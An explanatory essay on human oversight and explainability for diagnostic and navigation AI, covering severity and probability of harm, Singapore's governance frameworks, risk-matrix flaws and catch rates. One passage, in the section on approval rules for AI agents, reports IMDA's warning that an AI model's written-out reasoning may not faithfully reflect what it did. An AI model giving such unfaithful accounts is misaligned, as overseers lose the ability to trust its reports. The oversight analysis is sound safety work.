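# Explainability and human oversight of AI in medical diagnosis and route recommendation: judging the severity and probability of harm

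## What counts as harm, human oversight and an explanation

Explainability and human oversight are two safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose mistakes can hurt people. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system produced a given output. Human oversight means that a person supervises the system and can usually change what it does or undo the effects. Both take time and money, so nobody applies them in full to every output. People usually decide how much of each an output needs by considering the harm it could do if it were wrong.

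If a program that reads scans wrongly displays "no cancer" to a doctor, the patient goes home without treatment and the tumour keeps growing. The patient cannot notice the mistake, and the doctor can notice it only by examining the scan again. Otherwise it stays hidden until symptoms appear or a later scan shows a larger tumour, perhaps months afterwards. If a phone on a dashboard wrongly displays an instruction to turn left, the driver usually loses a few minutes. The driver is also the person best placed to notice the mistake, often within seconds, because a no-entry sign is visible through the windscreen. Occasionally a wrong turn leads into deep water or off a broken bridge, and the driver has only those few seconds to notice and stop.

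### Harm, severity and probability

Harm is injury or loss to a person, including the loss that follows from a missed or late diagnosis. In the scan example, the disease injures the patient, but the wrong output deprives the patient of the treatment a right one would have brought. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard known as ISO 14971, also counts damage to property and the environment as harm. It distinguishes harm from a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, and from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to a hazard. A wrong "no cancer" in a file that nobody has opened is a hazard. Once a doctor relies on it to send the patient home, the patient is in a hazardous situation, so a human check has to catch the error before then.

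Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, including whether anyone can reverse it. The harm from a route that takes ten minutes too long ends when the driver arrives. The severity of a late diagnosis is harder to judge, since a week's delay may make no difference, but after a year the disease may no longer be curable.

Probability of harm is how often using the system leads to harm, counted per use or per period. The choice of count makes much difference to how serious the risk seems. One injury per million trips sounds negligible, but at that rate an app that guided ten million trips a day would injure ten people daily. The probability of harm also differs from the probability of error, because most wrong turns hurt nobody.

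ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. There are several methods of combining the two, but all require assessing each separately first, because a death is equally severe whether it is rare or common. Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, warns against severity classes such as "potentially fatal", because "potentially" already describes probability.

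### Three levels of human involvement

The standard terms for human oversight describe a person's position relative to a "loop" that runs from the system's output to its effect. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's data-protection regulator (PDPC), uses these terms and is the source of the examples below.

With a human-in-the-loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. For example, software suggests possible diagnoses, and the doctor decides on one. With a human-over-the-loop, the system runs while a person supervises and can take over. For example, a navigation app plans the route and gives directions throughout the trip, but the driver can change the route to avoid a traffic jam. With a human-out-of-the-loop, the system's decision takes effect and no person can override it at that moment, as when an online shop picks the products a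 visitor sees.

These labels show who can stop an output, but not how well that person uses the power. The boundaries between them are also not sharp, as navigation shows. The driver turns the wheel, so on a strict reading every instruction needs the driver's approval. PDPC treats the driver as a supervisor, presumably because the directions continue by default and the driver steps in only to change them. A doctor who approves dozens of results at the end of a shift may be in much the same position, however the hospital classifies the role.

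People can still oversee an AI system after they are taken out of the loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects a single output before it does harm, from oversight of a system's record over days or weeks, which leads to retraining or redesign. The slower kind can protect future patients, but it comes too late for a patient whose scan the system has already misread.

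### Three things called an explanation

An explanation is information that comes with an output and bears on why the system produced it. In practice, people use the word for three different things.

An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can follow. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, gives the example of the equation doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. It takes nine main inputs, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking, and only multiplies and adds them. A similarly interpretable route planner would add up the expected minutes on each stretch of road and pick the route with the smallest total, so a driver who can see the minutes could redo the sum.

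Following a model's calculation is useful because it lets a person object to a step in it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died as a result. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern. A doctor who can see that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk has grounds to object, which the final score alone would not provide.

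A model built from simple parts can still be hard for people to follow. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could start with the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Long lists of rules and deep decision trees fail this test, and a compact neural network (a model built from many small, linked calculations) may come closer to passing. A route search across a whole city also fails, even though each step is only addition.

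A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after the result, of a model whose calculation a person cannot follow. It explains how the model behaved and why, rather than how the model functions, a distinction drawn in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018). For a scan, it is often a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the result. In a car, it might be a line of text, such as "avoids heavy traffic on the bridge", attached to a route whose travel times a neural network estimated.

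Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that separate explanations of black box models are a poor basis for serious decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, without identifying them. She adds that even a correct explanation may leave out what matters. Her example is a pair of heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute", which look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

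Rudin proposes building interpretable models from the start. She reports that they often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful measurements, but concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, which much diagnostic AI relies on. Lipton is more accepting of explanations given after the fact, because people explain their own decisions this way without revealing how their brains reached them, and listeners still learn something. That seems right, but a person can learn something about a model without finding out that it misread a particular scan.

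For that purpose, a person needs the remaining kind of explanation, which is evidence that lets them check the answer without knowing how the system reached it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they make such checking possible. Their main example is a program that is asked whether a maze has a way through, answers yes and draws the path. The person doesn't need to know how the program found the path, because they can check it by tracing the line, which is faster than solving the maze.

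An explanation has to give evidence that fits the question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which exit is nearest. A path to the recommended exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, since either of the others might be closer. They conjecture, but have not tested, that people would benefit only from seeing the shortest path to all three. This applies fairly directly to roads, where a single blue line on a map lets a driver check that a route exists, but the driver needs to see the alternatives and their times to check that it is the fastest.

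In diagnosis, the equivalent is a program that marks a suspected bleed on a head scan so that the radiologist can check that spot for blood. A heat map can also do this when it highlights something a doctor can recognise. But while a marked spot can support the claim that there is a bleed, it cannot support a claim such as "there is no cancer", because the doctor has to read the entire image to verify that. Fok and Weld are doubtful about medicine in general, and list it among the fields where the usual explanations do not let a person verify the answer.

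### What a track record can and cannot tell

Shah holds that in medicine good test results can often take the place of an explanation. Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown a benefit, and people rely on weather forecasts with a good record without asking how they are made. The two main test results for a diagnostic program are sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom it correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. The counts below are invented for illustration and assume that 1,000 people have a scan, 10 of them have cancer, and the program's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

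| | Has cancer | Does not have cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags cancer | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Program reports "no cancer" | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 9 out of 10, and specificity is 891 out of 990. Only 9 of the 108 flagged people have cancer, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones that even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. The same happens with ordinary blood tests. *Liver function tests in patients with hypertension in primary care* reports a sensitivity of 61.3% and a specificity of 73.8% for the full panel of tests. For the individual tests, between 0.2% and 8.9% of abnormal results came from patients who had liver disease.

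The bottom row of the table matters more for oversight. A "no cancer" result is right 891 times in 892, but the program still misses one cancer in ten. A doctor can expect about one mistake in every 892 "no cancer" results. To find it, the doctor would have to reread up to 892 scans, nearly all of which the program classified correctly.

Attention also fades in that setting. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led the person to reject it. It causes errors of omission, as when a doctor overlooks a visible tumour that the program did not flag, and errors of commission, as when a driver follows an instruction past a no-entry sign.

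Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that the bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to focus on other things when a machine is nearly always right. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* states that heavy workload, complex tasks and lack of time make the bias worse, and that precautions can reduce it but cannot reliably remove it.

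### When a human check can work

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a person's presence has no value in itself. A useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a person notices and corrects before they do harm. If a program misses ten cancers and the doctor finds four of them in time, the catch rate for missed cancers is 40%, and the other six patients gain nothing from the doctor's review. The catch rate does not include the harm a person can add by overruling correct outputs.

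The claim to test against real cases is that a person in the loop reduces harm only if that person can detect the error, has time to act and has the authority to do so. Detection and authority correspond to two conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: knowing enough about the situation to see what needs doing, and having enough causal power to do it. They warn about false options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. They treat time pressure as something that can undermine both conditions. Time should be a separate condition when the cases include cars, because a driver may see the danger clearly and have full control of the wheel but need two more seconds to avoid a crash.

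Oversight fails at different points in the opening examples. The doctor has the authority to reject "no cancer" and, on a quiet day, the time, but has no sign that the AI is wrong about this scan. The driver also has the authority to reject a route and can easily spot a no-entry sign, but cannot see a washed-out road beyond the next bend until the car is almost on it. An explanation can help people detect errors, but it cannot give a driver more time before a junction or give a junior doctor the authority to overrule a hospital's protocol.

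Sterz and colleagues also require that overseers can keep control of their own attention and that they want to prevent the harm. A person could therefore meet the conditions of detection, time and authority and still let errors through, out of boredom or misplaced trust. Measuring the catch rate would show whether that happens often enough to matter.

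## Singapore's matrix for deciding when a human must be involved

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. It suggests that they rate the probability and severity of the harm a decision could cause, then use those ratings to choose how closely a person should oversee the system. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released the guide in January 2019 and a second edition in January 2020.

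Organisations that follow the guide must still obey the law, and some sectors, including healthcare, may have stricter rules. PDPC wrote the guide for organisations that deploy AI at scale, and excludes those that only update off-the-shelf software to a version that includes AI. The guide would probably not cover a clinic whose scan viewer gains an AI feature in a routine update, although a missed tumour would harm a patient there as much as at a hospital that commissioned the same feature.

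Before rating any harm, an organisation decides what it wants from the AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs that against the risks. PDPC advises organisations to document this assessment and review it periodically. The organisation that gains from automation also rates the harm, most of which may fall on other people.

### What the doctor and the driver need to know

In PDPC's human-in-the-loop example, a doctor faces an unfamiliar condition and makes the final diagnosis. The system must give the doctor enough information to make an informed decision. PDPC suggests including the factors the system used, their values and weights, and correlations.

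This is easy for an interpretable model such as the equation for heart attack and stroke risk, where the weights are the numbers that multiply each measurement. A doctor could spot a cholesterol reading that belongs to another patient. The same list is of little use for a neural network that reads scans, because its inputs are the brightness values of a huge number of pixels, and knowing one pixel's weight would not help a doctor find a tumour.

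PDPC accepts that some models cannot be explained. For these, it suggests that organisations explain how they use the predictions, or document that the model is repeatable, so that it gives the same result in the same situation. Repeatability shows that a result did not occur by chance, but a repeatable model may still miss the same tumour every time.

The example is also harder than it looks because the condition is unfamiliar. A doctor who has rarely seen a disease has the most to gain from the AI's suggestions but is less able to judge whether the factors and weights behind them make sense.

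PDPC illustrates human-over-the-loop oversight with a driver using a GPS system, but does not list what the driver must be told. The system offers several routes, but a driver could choose among them without learning that a bridge on one has collapsed. For safety-critical systems in general, PDPC recommends ensuring that a person can take control and has enough information to make meaningful decisions, or that the system can shut down safely if human control is impossible. It does not specify whether navigation counts as safety-critical.

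### Four cells and one worked example

The matrix has two rows for severity and two columns for probability. PDPC works through only one case, an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically. The table shows where that case falls.

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | No level assigned | No level assigned |
| Low severity | Human-out-of-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop |

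The harm in this example is a recommendation that does not meet the customer's perceived needs. PDPC rates its severity as low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. It says the probability may be high or low, depending on how good the AI is, and concludes that no human needs to intervene. The conclusion therefore depends on severity alone, and the example does not show when probability would change it.

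The reason for the low severity rating is also questionable. A customer's freedom to refuse reduces the probability of harm but not its severity. It is also a human check, since nobody buys the food until the customer approves. By the same reasoning, a hospital could rate a wrong diagnosis as low in severity because a doctor decides whether to accept it, and then conclude that no doctor is needed. To avoid this circular reasoning, an organisation should first rate the harm as if nobody were checking, and then ask what a check would add.

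The matrix is never applied to the GPS example. PDPC's summary sheet *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) comes closest. It ranks recommendation engines, GPS navigation and medical diagnosis from lowest to highest on a single scale of "severity and probability of harm", but doesn't rate navigation's severity and probability separately.

A navigation app is hard to place in the matrix because it can cause harms that differ in severity and probability. Wrong turns that add ten minutes to a trip are minor and fairly common, but a wrong turn into deep water is very rare and can kill. The app therefore belongs in two cells, and PDPC assigns no level of human involvement to the cell that covers the rare deaths. Diagnosis raises the same problem, since a program might often cause needless follow-up tests and occasionally miss a cancer.

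Computer Weekly reports that Singapore's DBS Bank considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose human-over-the-loop. The regional guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) uses the same three levels. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* reports that the guide recommends a human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems. That recommendation covers the matrix's top right cell but leaves open whether a severe, rare harm counts as high-risk.

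### Grab and the factors outside the matrix

Grab, a Singapore company that offers ride-hailing and food delivery, uses AI to match drivers with trips. According to PDPC, the model considers which trips a driver prefers and where the driver likes to start and end the day. Grab makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. If each review took ten seconds, checking them all would require more than 800 people working at any moment. Grab also judged that a poor allocation usually does little or no harm to life. It therefore chose human-out-of-the-loop, and continuously reviews the model's performance.

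Grab itself rated the severity of harm as low, and the example gives no injury figures to support this. The rating seems plausible for most trips, although sending a tired driver on a long journey could be an exception. It also applies only to allocation. Grab's AI for detecting safety incidents needs its own rating, because a missed incident could leave a passenger in danger.

Suade Labs, another company in the guide, chose different levels of human involvement within a single product, which helps financial institutions report to regulators. A person approves the software's results because interpreting them takes expert knowledge and mistakes would be expensive. But Suade chose human-over-the-loop for tuning the balance between false alarms and misses, since customers disagree about which error is worse. A hospital could similarly distinguish between approving one patient's result and choosing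 how readily the program flags cancer, which affects every patient.

Grab's decision rested partly on feasibility, which is not on either axis of the matrix. In a footnote to the second edition, PDPC lists further factors that an organisation may consider:

- whether the harm is physical or intangible
- whether it is reversible, and whether the person can obtain recourse
- whether it is feasible or meaningful for a human to be involved.

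The severity of a harm depends partly on its nature and on whether it can be reversed. Recourse such as compensation may help a patient after a late diagnosis, but it does not cure the disease. Feasibility is a separate factor because it concerns whether a human check is practical rather than the harm itself.

Feasibility can also conflict with severity. For Grab, both were reasons not to involve a human. But PDPC also names driverless vehicles, whose mistakes can kill, as a case where a human-in-the-loop would be impractical. PDPC does not explain in the footnote which factor should prevail. An organisation that cannot provide a useful human check for a severe harm must still find another safeguard or not use the AI. PDPC similarly advises organisations to consider alternatives without AI if using it ethically costs more than the expected benefits.

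### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

Organisations have long used similar tables to rank other risks, from terrorism to highway construction. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that these tables can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. To see how this can happen, suppose that both axes in a simple version of Singapore's matrix run from 0 to 1, with the cut between low and high at 0.5. Suppose also that multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, which is the average harm per use.

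| | Probability | Severity | Cell | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.51 | 0.51 | High severity, high probability | 0.26 |
| Risk B | 0.49 | 1.0 | High severity, low probability | 0.49 |

Risk A is in the top cell because it is just above both cutoffs. Risk B has nearly twice the expected harm but is in a lower cell because its probability is just below 0.5. An organisation that required human approval only for risks in the top cell would require it for A but not for B.

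A single cell can also contain very different risks. A harm with a severity of 0.51 and a probability of 0.01 is in the same cell as B, although B's expected harm is almost 100 times greater. Cox says that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly selected pairs of hazards. This two-by-two version can do so for one pair in eight if the risks are spread evenly over the square, because only a risk in the top cell is certain to exceed one in the bottom cell. In every other pairing, either risk could be greater.

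The ranking can be worse than random when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common. For example, in a set of risks whose probability and severity always add up to 0.75, a risk with 0.375 on each axis has an expected harm of 0.14 and lands in the bottom cell. A risk with a severity of 0.7 and a probability of 0.05 lands in a higher cell, but its expected harm is only 0.035. Every risk in a higher cell of this set has less expected harm than every risk in the bottom cell, so the matrix gets all of these comparisons wrong. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), such mixtures are quite common in practice. Navigation seems to fit this pattern, since delays are common and deaths are rare.

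These examples assume that severity can be meaningfully measured in numbers and that only the average harm matters. A hospital might reasonably prioritise preventing one death over preventing many recoverable injuries, even if it calculated the same expected harm for both. It would then be deliberately ranking the severe but rare risk higher. The matrix does not record whether anyone made that choice, which may be why Cox wants users to explain carefully the judgements behind the matrix.

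The severity and probability ratings are subjective, and Cox warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. PDPC leaves each sector to define harm and calculate both ratings, so the maker of a navigation app could count injuries per trip while a road safety agency counted them per day.

Cox's objection that matters most for human oversight is that a matrix cannot show where to use resources to reduce risk. Reviewers' time is one such resource, and its value depends on the share of errors they catch. If reviewers caught 10% of the errors behind risk B, they would prevent about 0.05 of expected harm. If they caught 80% of those behind risk A, they would prevent about 0.21. Reviewing A would then do more good, even though A is the smaller risk. The matrix's two axes measure how much a system needs a safeguard, but not how effective human review would be.

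### What a coarse matrix is still good for

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) takes these criticisms further, listing 24 problems and proposing fully quantitative assessment instead. That would be better where good figures exist, but an organisation may have few before it starts using a system.

Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but defends them, partly because they prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. To use even a coarse matrix, somebody has to consider how bad a wrong output would be and how often it would hurt someone. Without a matrix, a company might choose full automation simply because it is cheaper.

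Writing the answer down also lets other people check it. If a hospital expects its program to cause no more than two late cancer diagnoses a year and later finds ten, it knows it has to reconsider its choice of oversight. A rating of "low" with no number attached would be much harder to prove wrong. A useful record would therefore name each harm separately, give the number behind each rating and state whether that number assumes a human check. The matrix is thus a reasonable way to start an assessment, but it works poorly as a rule for deciding the result.

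### Approval rules for AI agents

In January 2026, IMDA published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which builds on the 2020 guide. IMDA is the agency that acts as PDPC under Singapore's data-protection law. The new framework covers AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, such as sending messages or changing records.

IMDA still bases risk on likelihood and impact, and holds organisations and people accountable for what their systems do. It now lists factors that affect likelihood and impact instead of sorting risks into four cells. Impact depends, for example, on how much error the field can tolerate and whether the agent's actions are reversible. Likelihood depends on factors such as how complex the task is and how much freedom the agent has to plan its own steps. Reversibility, which was in a footnote in 2020, is now one of the main factors.

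The biggest change is that approval can apply to individual actions, so an agent may do most of its work alone but stop at certain checkpoints for a person's approval. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, including final decisions in healthcare, and for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median distance. Users can add their own checkpoints.

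This solves part of the problem with rating a whole navigation system, because ordinary routes can go ahead while a person reviews the unusual ones. But the rule has to identify the dangerous routes. A route twice the usual length is probably just wasteful, while one that crosses a collapsed bridge may be shorter than the alternatives and would never trigger the check. A rule meant to prevent severe harm would need information about the road, such as closures and flooding.

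IMDA also changes its advice on what the person should see. In 2020, the doctor was to get factors, values, weights and correlations. The newer advice is that an agent's request for approval should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. A person is more likely to read a short request, but can catch an error only if the request includes the evidence that would reveal it. Version 1.5, published in May 2026, adds that a request should make the risk clear and include useful extra data, such as a confidence score. It also warns that the reasoning an AI model writes out may not faithfully explain what the model did.

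A case study in IMDA's newer version shows how a company might sort tasks without the matrix. Dayos, an automation company, rated each type of request to its IT department on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. It did not rate probability. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Keeping the AI out of a task altogether was not an option in the three levels of 2020. Dayos reports the money it saved, but not how many errors the engineers caught.

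IMDA is more worried about weak human checks than PDPC was in 2020. It warns that people who approve many requests suffer from automation bias and alert fatigue, and advises organisations to audit whether their oversight still works. IMDA's newer version suggests measuring how long reviewers take to respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, because very quick responses or few changes may mean they are approving without looking. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

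These measures are useful warnings, but a low override rate is hard to interpret. In the invented cancer example, only one in 892 "no cancer" results was wrong. A perfect doctor would overrule about 0.1% of them and a doctor who approved everything would overrule none, so it might take hundreds of reviews to see any difference. To measure the catch rate, the hospital has to know which results were wrong. It could find out by following patients over time, or sooner by mixing scans with known cancers into the doctor's queue.

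## How to estimate the severity and probability of harm

Singapore's matrix requires one rating for severity and another for probability, but leaves each sector to decide how to produce them. Medical device makers have a more detailed method in ISO 14971, the standard behind the definitions of harm and hazard used here. They trace an error step by step until it injures someone, and a human check is one of the steps. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer chooses its own criteria in advance and compares its estimates with them.

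### From hazard to harm

ISO's guidance on the standard uses the example of an insulated wire under the cover of a medical device. The electricity is the hazard. It can reach the user only if the insulation cracks (probability 0.01), the cracked part falls off (0.1), the user turns the device on (0.1) and the user removes the cover (0.1). ISO treats these events as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 1 in 100,000. This is P1, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, which here means that a person is exposed to a live wire.

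P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation then leads to harm. ISO puts it at 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. The probability of each harm is P1 × P2, so with P1 at 0.00001, the probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

ISO applies the same split to a blood analyser that overstates glucose levels because the manufacturer miscalibrated it. The hazardous situation begins when a clinician receives the wrong result. Engineers estimate P1, because they know how the analyser fails. Medical experts estimate P2, which depends on whether the clinician believes the result, acts on it and injures the patient by doing so.

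Here the clinician's check is part of P2. In the earlier scan example, the hazardous situation began only when the doctor relied on "no cancer", so the check was part of P1. ISO lets the manufacturer choose where P1 ends and P2 begins, and the total probability is the same either way as long as the check is counted only once. A manufacturer could easily count it twice by lowering P1 because a doctor reviews each result, then using a P2 that also assumes a careful doctor.

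Multiplying also gives a wrong estimate if the steps are not independent. A doctor and a program may miss the same faint tumours. Doctors who find 90% of all tumours may find far fewer of the ones the program missed, so a hospital should measure how often doctors catch the program's errors.

In a forum exchange, Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), Dan O'Leary rejects the split as "pedagogical and not practical" and points out that it comes from an annex that creates no requirements. Jos van Vroonhoven, the convener of the standard's working group, agrees in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that the split is optional but considers it helpful. It seems worth keeping for diagnostic AI, because the people who can measure a program's errors rarely know what those errors do to patients.

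### Rating severity

Manufacturers define their own severity levels. The first two columns below follow an example from ISO's guidance, and the third adds illustrations from diagnosis and driving.

| Level | Result | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Death | A car drives off a broken bridge |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury | A missed eye disease leaves a patient blind |
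| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs medical or surgical treatment | A tumour found late needs a bigger operation |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no such treatment | A driver brakes hard and bruises a shoulder |
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | A route takes ten minutes too long |

"Late diagnosis" has no row of its own because it can lead to any of these results, and each needs its own P2. Van Vroonhoven advises against estimating only the worst case, since a less severe harm may be common enough to be the greater risk.

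### When nobody knows the probability

ISO recommends calculating a probability when there are enough data, and otherwise prefers a rough expert rating to a very uncertain number. If a manufacturer can estimate only one of P1 and P2, it can set the other to 1. For example, if a fault exposes one patient in 100 million to a hazard, the risk might be negligible even if every exposure caused injury, so the manufacturer wouldn't need to estimate P2. This shortcut works only when the resulting risk is clearly low or clearly high.

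If the probability of harm can't be estimated at all, ISO advises manufacturers to judge the risk by severity alone. They should then try to prevent the hazardous situation or stop it from leading to harm and, if they can do neither, reduce the severity of the harm.

ISO gives software failure as an example of an event whose probability is hard to estimate. Software fails because of coding mistakes rather than wear. A mistake stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, and then causes the same failure every time that combination recurs. *Medical device software*, a summary of guidance from the British standards body BSI, concludes that the risks from such mistakes must usually be judged on severity alone.

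IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, tells makers to assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. The probability of harm can still be lower, because it also depends on what happens after the failure. Johner Institute nevertheless objects that treating failure as certain would usually make the risk unacceptable, and recommends estimating how likely defects are.

Machine learning adds errors that are easier to measure. A program with no coding mistakes will still miss some cancers, because it learned from examples and some tumours look like healthy tissue. ISO's guidance on laboratory tests treats false negatives and false positives as hazards of normal use. A developer can estimate how often these errors occur by running the program on scans with known diagnoses. So it makes sense to measure the rate of missed tumours, and to keep the cautious assumption for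 a bug that attaches a result to the wrong patient.

In June 2026, ISO published separate guidance on machine learning in medical devices. It adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and is meant to be used alongside the older guidance, so the advice on unknown probabilities still applies. The final draft describes human oversight as critical for devices that can select and carry out a treatment with little or no action by the user. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the published version lists overtrust as a hazard but rarely includes ways to measure the risks it names. It also excludes large language models and other generative AI, so a company that builds a diagnostic chatbot can't rely on it.

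### Adding the human check

To estimate what a human check achieves, it helps to give the check its own place in the calculation:

**Expected harms = uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × chance that an uncaught error does harm**

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong in a way that could cause the harm in question. Each level of severity needs its own calculation. The example below uses invented numbers to compare a diagnostic tool with a route app at two catch rates.

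| | Route app, attentive drivers | Route app, less attentive drivers | Diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion routes | 1 billion routes | 100,000 readings |
| Dangerous error rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 99% | 50% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors | 1 | 50 | 70 |
| Uncaught errors that do harm | 50% | 50% | 20% |
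| Expected harms | 0.5 deaths | 25 deaths | 14 serious harms |
| Expected harms per use | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 40 million | About 1 in 7,100 |

An expected 0.5 deaths means an average of one death for every two billion routes. The app makes the same number of dangerous errors in both columns, but 50 times as many people die when drivers catch half of them instead of 99%. Deaths depend on the errors drivers miss, which fall from 50 to 1 in every 100 when the catch rate roughly doubles.

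As with injuries per trip and per day, the comparison depends on whether we count harm per use or in total. A single reading by the diagnostic tool is thousands of times more likely to cause serious harm than a single route is to cause a death, even with the less attentive drivers. But those drivers suffer 25 deaths in total, and the patients suffer 14 serious harms. A patient deciding whether to accept a reading needs to know the risk per use, while a company or regulator deciding how much to spend on safety also needs to know the total.

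ISO lets manufacturers count probability per use, per device, per hour or within a population. In its five-level example, the lowest level, "improbable", covers anything below one in a million. If a company applied that scale per route, it would rate a death as improbable at either catch rate, so 0.5 deaths and 25 deaths would get the same rating.

The table counts deaths and serious harms separately because converting one into the other requires a judgement. If one death counts as much as ten serious harms, the app with attentive drivers scores 5 and the diagnostic tool scores 14. If a death counts as much as 100 serious harms, the app scores 50 and becomes the greater risk. The scores are equal when a death counts as much as 28 serious harms. An organisation that chooses a weight should report the unweighted counts beside the score.

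Without a human check, the same errors would cause 50 deaths on the roads and 20 serious harms among patients. The attentive drivers therefore prevent 49.5 deaths, and the doctors prevent 6 serious harms. If nobody has measured the catch rate, setting it to zero is equivalent to ISO's cautious assumption.

Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the theoretical risk a device would pose without a safeguard that is always part of its design. That is sensible for a safeguard such as a cover that comes with every device. But a doctor's attention varies between hospitals and shifts, and the organisation may still be deciding whether to require a doctor's review. To judge how much a review would help, it needs to estimate the harm both with and without one.

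The catch rate doesn't count harm from overruling correct outputs, so the formula leaves it out too. Gaube and colleagues say that the most demanding form of oversight has to reduce this harm as well. If doctors wrongly overruled 30 of the invented tool's 99,900 correct readings, and a fifth of those mistakes did serious harm, the 6 resulting harms would cancel the review's entire benefit. In practice the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful, since wrongly ordering another scan usually does less damage than wrongly dismissing a tumour.

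### What makes an error easy to catch

Some errors are easier for people to detect than others. According to ISO's guidance on laboratory tests, clinicians tend to question a result that contradicts other evidence or is incompatible with life, but are likely to accept a wrong result that is plausible. If a test of human oversight mixes both kinds of error, the overall detection rate could therefore look good even though doctors miss most of the plausible errors.

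*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) also includes detectability as one of the three parts of "decision consequence", along with severity and probability. It combines decision consequence with the AI's influence on the decision, and recommends closer human control as the resulting risk rises. Presumably an error that is hard to detect raises the rating and so leads to more human involvement, but human reviewers are least able to catch that kind of error. Low detectability is therefore a good reason to add some further safeguard, such as a second test, rather than rely on another person looking at the same output.

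ISO ranks safeguards by how well they generally work: safe design first, then protective measures such as guards and alarms, and finally information such as warnings, instructions and training. A manual that tells doctors to verify every result belongs to the last group. Manufacturers must verify that every safeguard is effective, including information, which ISO suggests testing with users. Mixing cases of known cancer into a doctor's queue would be one such test.

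### How the road-vehicle standard rates the driver

Under ISO 26262, the standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers assume that a system has failed and rate severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly the failure could injure people, and exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability rates the human check separately, as the ability of the driver or others on the road to avoid the harm.

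The controllability classes correspond roughly to catch rates. In class C1, at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid the harm; in C2, at least 90% can; and in C3, fewer than 90% can. In the invented example, the attentive drivers would be in C1 and the less attentive ones in C3.

The three ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D, the strictest. In an everyday driving situation, a failure that could kill requires level D if it is in C3, but only level B if it is in C1. The requirement is also lower for situations that drivers rarely meet, such as a broken bridge. In the lowest exposure class above zero, a potentially fatal failure in C3 requires only level A.

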